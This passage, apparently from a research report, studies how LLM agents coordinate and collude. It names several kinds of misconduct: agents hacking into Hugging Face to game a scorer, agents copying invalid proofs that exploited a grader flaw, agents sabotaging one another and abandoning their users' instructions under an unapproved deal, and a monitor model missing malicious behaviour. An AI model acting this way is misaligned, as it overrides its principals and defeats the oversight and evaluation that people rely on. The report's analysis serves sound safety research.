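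The comparison isolates the effect of the tool, the channel or the partner only if nothing else changes. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, show how easily other things can change. They asked groups of eight copies of one model to divide a budget, and gave the two halves of each group different briefing documents. Some groups then held 30 rounds of conversations and others held none. Every copy answered a ten-item personality questionnaire, unrelated to the budget, at the start and the end.

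In both of the budget problems tested, the answers of copies that had talked shifted by about 0.9 points more than those of idle copies, in total across five personality traits. Zheng and colleagues also had some copies complete the same number of writing steps alone, and their answers shifted by about 0.7 points more than those of idle copies. Most of the apparent effect of interaction therefore also appeared in copies that worked alone, and the remaining difference of about 0.2 points could be due to chance.

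A fair baseline for the repository would therefore have each agent review the same changes and write the same number of notes without seeing the other agents' work. The test would also need many repositories. Zheng and colleagues argue that each interacting group counts as only one observation because its members influence each other, so eight groups of eight agents would provide eight observations rather than 64.

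Separate runs are especially useful when agents share a model, because copies often make the same choice without any contact. Suppose two copies review the same changes separately. Half the changes are simple, and each copy approves all of them. The other half are difficult, and each copy approves 40 per cent of those. Each copy approves 70 per cent overall, so if their choices were unrelated, both would approve 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent, of the changes. In fact, they both approve at least

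0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.58

or 58 per cent, because both find the same changes simple. If they also approve the same difficult changes, the figure is 70 per cent. Anyone who compared the real repository with the 49 per cent would report coordination that required no contact at all.

Separate runs remove this error, but they also miss any harm caused by habits the agents share. If both copies approve difficult changes without reading them, whether they work together or apart, the difference between the runs will be zero. The comparison shows whether contact changed the agents' behaviour, but an employer who wants to know whether unread code is getting into the library needs to check the reviews directly.

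Researchers can also rerun the whole group from the same starting point and see which patterns recur. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) describes ten such runs of a simulated social network of 50 agents. The agents had different personas, no assigned goal and a free choice of whom to contact. In every run, they contacted many others early on, then settled into a small number of lasting pairs. Some pairs recurred across runs more often than chance would explain.

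Some agents form more lasting partnerships than others, which could by itself bring the same pairs together repeatedly. Alisch and colleagues calculated a stricter baseline that kept each agent's number of lasting partners but shuffled who those partners were. The same pairs still recurred more often than this baseline predicted in their main set-up, but not in the other combinations of model and personas they tested. Agreement between separate runs can therefore come from the agents' make-up. If two of the repository's agents paired up in eight runs out of ten, this would probably not be chance, but it might only mean that one writes database code and the other is good at checking it.

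The most common false alarm from a comparison with separate runs would be useful teamwork, because agents that divide a job sensibly behave very differently from agents working alone. A difference from the baseline shows that the interaction mattered, but showing whether it did harm requires a separate measure of who gained and who lost.

### Information held jointly

A third method looks for coordination in the group's own record, so it needs neither a best result nor a separate run for comparison. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) distinguishes synergy, which is information available only from the parts together, from redundancy, which is information that each part provides by itself. For example, when a staircase lamp has a switch at each end of the stairs, flipping either switch turns the lamp on or off, so you need to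 know the positions of both to tell whether it is on. Two agents that always act alike can provide only redundancy, because watching one gives you the same information as watching both.

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tested for synergy in a guessing game. Ten agents each chose a whole number from 0 to 50, and their numbers had to add up to a hidden target. They could not communicate, did not know the size of their group, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If the target is 87 and all ten guess 8, the total is 80. If they all then guess 9, the total is 90, and identical agents can alternate between these two totals forever. To reach 87, the agents must choose different numbers, for example with seven guessing 9 and three guessing 8.

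One of Riedl's tests uses mutual information, written I, which measures in bits how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Here the group error is the group's total minus the target:

score = I(group error now; group error next round) − Σ I(one agent's guess now; group error next round)

The sum covers all ten agents, so if the current error provides 0.5 bits about the next one and each agent's guess provides 0.02, the score is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. A positive score means the group's behaviour is more predictable than its members' separate guesses can explain. If the agents move together and each guess provides 0.5 bits, the score is 0.5 − 5 = −4.5. The sum counts this shared information ten times, so redundancy can hide real synergy.

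Short records tend to make such scores too high, so Riedl compared them with scores from records shuffled to break the links between agents or between rounds. He ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions: plain instructions, instructions with a persona, and instructions with a persona and advice to think about what the others might do. After correction, typical scores were above zero in all three conditions. Only about 3.5 per cent of groups passed the test individually at the 5 per cent level, no more than would be expected by chance, so the evidence comes from pooling many groups and is of little use for judging any one of them.

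The choice of baseline also matters. Riedl used a second test, which looks for synergy in pairs of agents, and repeated it with guesses sorted into three levels instead of two. When he removed steady trends over time, the plain and persona conditions passed and the third failed. When he compared the agents with simulated players that only followed the feedback, the results reversed. He considers the second comparison stricter and attributes the third condition's earlier failure to sparse data. He may be right, but anyone studying a less familiar task would have even less basis for choosing between the two baselines.

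Groups' success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups did better when they had both, which Riedl interprets as a need for shared aims as well as different roles. His measure is designed to detect this kind of teamwork and has no way to distinguish it from collusion.

It would also miss the simplest form of tacit collusion. If two firms charge 1.92 in every round, their prices never vary, so they provide no information and the score is zero. Agents that approve every change would also score zero. In the repository, an analyst would also have to choose the group's signal, such as the number of changes waiting for review, and a different choice could give a different result. Riedl and Rosas accept that claims about synergy depend on such choices. They add that a full breakdown becomes impractical with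 six or more agents, which is why researchers often analyse only pairs.

### Comparing the sizes

None of these measures can be compared directly with Δ. A rise of 0.51 in a collusion score on a five-point scale has no equivalent in profit, and neither does a score in bits. A regret of 0.13 is not comparable either, although both regret and Δ can run from 0 to 1, because regret measures how far a team falls short of its best result and Δ measures how far firms have moved from competition towards theirs.

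A version of Δ for tasks that have scores can have different values depending on its starting point. Δ starts from the price at which no firm gains by changing its price alone. In the meeting example, two outcomes have the equivalent property that nobody gains by changing their choice alone. In one, everyone chooses Tuesday, and Ana and Ben earn 8 points between them. In the other, the split meeting, they both choose Monday, Cara doesn't, and they earn 10. The most they could earn is 14, so the split meeting gives them (10 − 8)/(14 − 8), or a third, of the possible gain when measured from the Tuesday outcome, but zero when measured from the split meeting itself.

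A control run can establish whether agents coordinated by showing where they end up when the suspected pair has no private contact. If the task is also scored, researchers can make a rough comparison with Δ, though the result will depend on the control chosen. Without a common score, they can compare only the direction of an effect, such as whether a private channel increases coordination in the repository as it does in a market. An incident in a real deployment usually has neither a control run nor a score, so it can show that agents coordinated but not whether the effect was larger or smaller than a Δ of 0.55.

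## What has happened when general-purpose agents met in open settings?

In 2026, general-purpose agents in open settings attacked a company together, copied one another's cheating and sabotaged one another's work. On a social network with more than a million registered agents, however, they seem to have largely ignored one another. Several of these cases include records of the agents' messages and reasoning, which are better evidence about causes than a price chart. Where agents coordinated, they relied on open messages, imitation and perhaps habits learned in training, while retaliation did little to sustain the coordination.

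### A message board among isolated agents

In July 2026, OpenAI ran several models through ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test hacking ability. In each task, an agent has to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone.

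METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened next. METR is a research organisation that tests AI models, and one of the three investigators came from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found it could leave messages for other agents in a shared system and asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

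The agents were trying to pass their tests. Within hours they had worked out what the flags were, but they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped to find clues about the scorer at Hugging Face. METR used AI agents to label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest period, and each agent could have several reasons.

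| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer, or information about it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR did not have time to check these labels in detail. The same analysis listed the scorer as the main motive for about 60 per cent of the agents, and solutions or other agents' attempts for about 30 per cent. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. The two motives are hard to separate because a record of an earlier attempt might contain both a solution and evidence of how the scorer had treated it.

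Either way, the attack gained the agents nothing. OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had. Hundreds of them kept working for days because they shared the mistaken belief that they could not.

The group became fairly organised. One agent with a large budget sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Agents posted HOLD to ask others to wait and VETO to block a plan. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically.

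Some agents also gave up their own runs for the group by carrying out experiments that were likely to ruin their tasks but could produce information useful to everyone. Agents acting as recruiters looked for others with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer.

Suppose a volunteer has a probability p of passing its own test. Running its experiment removes that chance but raises the chance of each of n other agents by r. The group's expected gain is n × r − p passes, which is 0.48 when p = 0.02, n = 500 and r = 0.001. The volunteer loses 0.02 expected passes and gets nothing back, so an agent that cared only about its own score would refuse unless p was zero.

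Many volunteers thought p was close to zero because they had already seen the flag and expected the scorer to disqualify them for it. One described its own utility as "maybe already near zero" and concluded that the sacrifice was rational. Another agent had been the first to propose one kind of experiment, but it cancelled its own version because it put the risk to its task at perhaps more than 20 per cent. The agents' generosity therefore depended partly on how much they stood to lose. Still, METR noticed no free-riding, and explicit trades of favours were only a very small minority of the activity on the board.

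Retaliation therefore explains little here. In the pricing game, a firm that undercuts takes customers from its rival, so collusion needs something to deter undercutting. On the message board, an agent that passed its test took nothing from the others, and a general way to pass would have helped them all. Agents used persuasion to pressure reluctant volunteers. For instance, when one agent tried to postpone an experiment it had promised, another urged it to keep its word because the result could save hundreds of others.

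Cooperation also broke down at times. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and took their silence as consent. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes a complaint that another agent's programs were blocking a queue and that their owner had "ignored our pause requests". METR found it hard to tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them.

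### Invalid proofs

In a mathematics study by Google DeepMind, agents competed for the same problems, yet cheating still spread among them. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, DeepMind gave 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro 71 conjectures to prove in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. It told them to collaborate and forbade them to cheat. The agents had a public board, private messages and a shared library that automatically published every proof the grader accepted. Only the first agent to solve a problem could get credit for it.

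In just under an hour, the agents properly solved 37 problems. Then one agent found a flaw in the grader and began to submit invalid proofs. Others saw these proofs in the library and copied the method. Within 27 minutes the agents had "solved" the remaining 34 problems, about one every 48 seconds, so an honest proof that took half an hour would have come too late.

Nine agents cheated without hesitation, and five more cheated after first refusing. Another 24 refused and objected, while 62 never noticed the cheating. Of the 38 agents that knew about it, 14 (37 per cent) joined in and 24 (63 per cent) objected. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs but gives no figures for them.

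According to the researchers, whom Clark quotes in *Import AI 472*, some of the five agents that changed their minds had seen the grader accept invalid proofs without penalty and decided that the warning against cheating was a bluff. Others gave up on honest work after repeatedly losing problems to cheats. The library thus showed agents both how to cheat and that cheating went unpunished.

DeepMind's cheating agents took problems from each other as well as from honest agents, so they were closer to firms undercutting one another than to a cartel. The spread of cheating looks a little like the contagion strategy, in which players who meet a defector start defecting themselves, but the agents did not cheat to punish anyone. Contagion protects cooperation only because players fear setting it off.

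The objectors did try to impose penalties to defend the rules. One went on strike until the organisers restored order, several proposed repairs to the grader, and others demanded that the cheats lose their credit. None of this harmed the cheats, because the agents could not remove invalid proofs and nobody read their complaints during the run. The strike may even have helped the cheats by leaving more of the problems to them.

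On OpenAI's message board, by contrast, METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. One possible reason is that DeepMind's agents had a feedback channel that they thought led to the organisers, whereas some of OpenAI's saw no way to report anything. Anderson suggests another, that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The models were different too, so the comparison cannot show which explanation is right.

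### Sabotage and truces

Retaliation was easier to see when agents had incompatible goals. In one experiment, Anthropic asked three copies of the same model to convert a shared codebase to different languages. The copies did not know about each other at first. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model, for up to four hours per run.

Whichever model they ran, Anthropic's agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them. In fact, each agent was only following its instructions. Firms in Green and Porter's model also punish each other for events that are nobody's fault, but they resume cooperating after a fixed time. Anthropic's agents had no such rule and no earlier cooperation to resume, so retaliation tended to escalate.

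The endings varied greatly between models. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce that all three agents accepted. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended when one agent locked the others out or never settled. But agents running the Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace, so greater capability did not simply make agents more peaceful.

A truce cannot give all three agents what they want, but it can spare them the losses from fighting. Suppose success is worth 10 to each agent and failure is worth nothing, each has a one-in-three chance of winning, and each loses 2 if they fight. Fighting is then worth 10/3 − 2, or about 1.3, to each agent, while a fair contest without fighting is worth about 3.3.

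In several runs, agents running Mythos 5 agreed on such a contest and compared how well their programs performed. In one run, the agent programming in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour its own program. The other two agents accepted its victory and gave up their tasks.

That ending was peaceful, but it was unsanctioned coordination, because two agents abandoned their users' instructions under a deal no user had approved. Many other truces are easier to defend because the agents removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked a human to step in.

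### Failures to coordinate

Agents can also get in each other's way without hostility. In one run of Anthropic's job-queue experiment, agents sent about 20,500 requests for every job that the shared system accepted. They would probably all have done better if they had all sent fewer requests, much as firms do better if none of them cuts its price, but they did not learn to hold back.

Anthropic suggests that a central forum for agreeing on rules might help, but a forum has not always been enough. Agents that built a game together had one, yet they merged a smaller share of their proposed changes as groups grew from 10 agents to 80. A group of 80 agents running Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 proposals and a group of 80 running Opus 4.6 opened 980, and both groups closed few of them.

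Agents can also struggle to pool information. In another Anthropic test, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, and each member held facts that the others lacked. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while groups running other models did so only 17 to 36 per cent of the time. A single agent that had all the facts was almost always right.

Even when coordination works, it may help less than it seems to. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 software projects for security flaws and gave them a forum for sharing and reviewing findings. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents working separately. But the group processed about four times as much text, and roughly half the flaws it found were outside the parts of the code that the separate agents had been told to search. Within those parts, the two methods found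 a similar number of flaws for the same amount of text.

### A social network for agents

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents modelled on Reddit, opened in January 2026. By 2 February it had reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026). The site shows what happens when agents can interact freely but have no common task.

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that Moltbook had many of the statistical regularities seen in human communities, along with some distinctive patterns. *Form Without Function* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 150,000 agents by Lin and colleagues (2026), who coined the term "silicon sociology" for such research. The agents had formed communities around subjects such as philosophy, travel and consciousness.

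*Form Without Function* objects that this work did not examine whether the communities functioned as communities, for example by staying on topic and keeping conversations going. This work also did not trace the agents' behaviour to the platform's instruction files. If those files told agents what to do on the site, some of the apparent social order may have come from them.

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) looked directly for influence and found little. Agents ignored the community's feedback and did not adapt to those they interacted with. Their topics seemed to depend on their underlying model or initial instructions. No agent kept a leading position for long, and the agents had no shared memory of who was influential.

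Both sets of findings can be true, because communities can form without agents influencing one another. Suppose that out of every 1,000 agents, 300 have instructions that favour philosophy and 50 have instructions that favour travel. If each agent posts about the topic its instructions favour, the site will have a large philosophy group and a small travel group, even if no agent reads what the others write.

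Moltbook therefore gives little support to the idea that agents will coordinate whenever enough of them can talk. The agents on OpenAI's message board had the same obstacle and a reason to pool their efforts, while Moltbook's agents had no such reason. De Marzo and colleagues' agents followed a majority with nothing to gain, but the program showed them every agent's current choice before each decision. Moltbook is also an imperfect test because nobody can be sure who was posting. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* mentions debates about whether the accounts belonged to agents and to what extent humans were present on the site.

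### Messages, imitation and deference

The four cases differ from the pricing experiments in how behaviour spread, and also in what retaliation did.

| Setting | Could the agents gain together? | How behaviour spread | Part played by retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing experiments | Yes, from high prices | Trial and error, or knowledge from training text | Important in some experiments, impossible in others |
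| OpenAI's message board | Yes, from a general way to pass | Messages, assignments and imitation | Little sign of any |
| DeepMind's mathematics study | Not from cheating, because they competed for problems | A shared library, then messages | Objectors could not make it effective |
| Anthropic's three agents | Only by avoiding a fight | Reactions to interference | Fuelled the conflict |
| Moltbook | No common task | Little sign of influence | No evidence either way |

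Open messages let agents share a plan that none of them had tried, as also happened in Anthropic's pricing game and in Vending-Bench Arena. Messages matter less once agents can see what others are doing. The agents that cheated in DeepMind's study needed only the library, not messages. Similarly, some reviewers in Shi and colleagues' game relaxed their standards after a partner had done so.

One of OpenAI's agents recognised that the attack was outside its task but decided to continue because "task impossible, peers doing it". Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in. That share doesn't prove imitation, because nearly all of these agents ran the same model, faced similar obstacles and read about the same breakthrough, so they might have made the same choice separately. To isolate imitation, researchers would have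 to offer some agents the same opportunity without mentioning that others had taken it. The five agents that changed their minds in DeepMind's study are better evidence of imitation, because they had refused to cheat before they saw what the others were doing.

Agents may also have joined the attack because another agent told them to. OpenAI describes one case in which an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a deadline six minutes away.

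OpenAI believes the agents got their habit of working with other agents from training. It trains its models to divide a task among several agents that report to each other through an official tool. In rare cases during training, agents without this tool improvised ways to contact each other, and training then reinforced the behaviour. Serious forms of unauthorised communication became much more frequent in one training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. This fits OpenAI's explanation, but comparing the model with a similar one that had never trained with the tool would be a stronger test. One researcher told METR that training agents to collaborate might explain why they obeyed one another, though METR did not investigate this.

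The order of events also suggests a learned habit. OpenAI erased an earlier message board when it rebuilt the shared system in early July. Agents started two new boards on 8 July, about five hours apart, and the agent behind the larger one did not know about the other. They did not need lasting partners or any memory of the erased board to do this.

This kind of learning differs from spontaneous coupling. In Banchio and Mantegazza's game, two programs drift together because the same events change both their estimates. Training a language model changes one set of parameters, and every copy inherits the result. Thousands of agents that have never met can therefore start out with the same tendency to look for one another.

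Clark describes similar behaviour on a German wiki, where agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's made about 18,000 posts in June, asking for answers and pooling results. According to Anderson, Britain's AI Security Institute found copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinating across separate test runs through public code repositories. He thinks Anthropic, too, probably trains its models to work with subagents, but this is a guess. He would find the behaviour less worrying if it came mostly from such training than if it were a general strategy that models had learned because it helps them succeed.

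### Collusion is one danger among several

Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, warns against treating collusion as the only way groups of agents can fail. He expects different kinds of training to produce different problems. Agents trained only to cooperate may defer too readily to a group. Those rewarded for their individual contributions may hide their work or claim credit for other agents' work, and those trained to compete may exploit or attack each other. Making agents more resistant to a group's goals could also make them more stubborn about their own, which could lead to the kind of fighting that Anthropic observed.

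He also argues that failures can spread quickly when agents share a model or an environment, so he recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from another family. METR's investigation illustrates the difficulty. Its staff had far too many records to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although agents running that model had taken part in the attack. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive.

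More speculatively, Anderson claims that groups of agents will tend to pursue more ambitious goals than individual agents do, because an agent with an ambitious goal has more reason to recruit others. He calls the evidence from the Hugging Face attack mixed, since the agents kept trying to do well on their tests. His article appeared on the same day as METR's report and does not use its findings, which support him only slightly. Two-thirds of the agents in METR's sample had a broader interest in infrastructure or login details, and OpenAI found that some had stopped considering what would help with their own task. But METR describes the attack as growing out of the effort to understand the scorer.

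### Similar agents in unusual tests

Most of this evidence comes from copies of a single model. About 95 per cent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran the same internal OpenAI model, all of DeepMind's agents ran Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Anthropic used three copies of one model in each conflict. The four companies' agents in the repository would be less alike. They might therefore be slower to copy one another or to accept another company's agent as a coordinator, but none of these cases tests that.

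OpenAI's tests were also unusual because it had reduced the models' safeguards and given some agents far more room for reasoning than its customers get. The set included 198 tasks (22 per cent) that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. In preliminary tests, the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products reduced the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Those tests measured break-ins, so they do not show whether agents would also stop contacting each other.

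But agents also get stuck in ordinary work. If someone added a test to the repository that no correct code could pass, all four companies' agents would face the same obstacle at the same time and could discuss it in the comment threads. They might report the faulty test or agree on a way around it.

It is harder to estimate how often agents would coordinate, because people investigate after something has gone wrong and rarely study groups in which nothing happened. OpenAI's case allows a rough calculation. If "tens of thousands" of agents means at least 20,000, no more than 6 per cent used the main message board. About 58 per cent of those that used it joined the attack.
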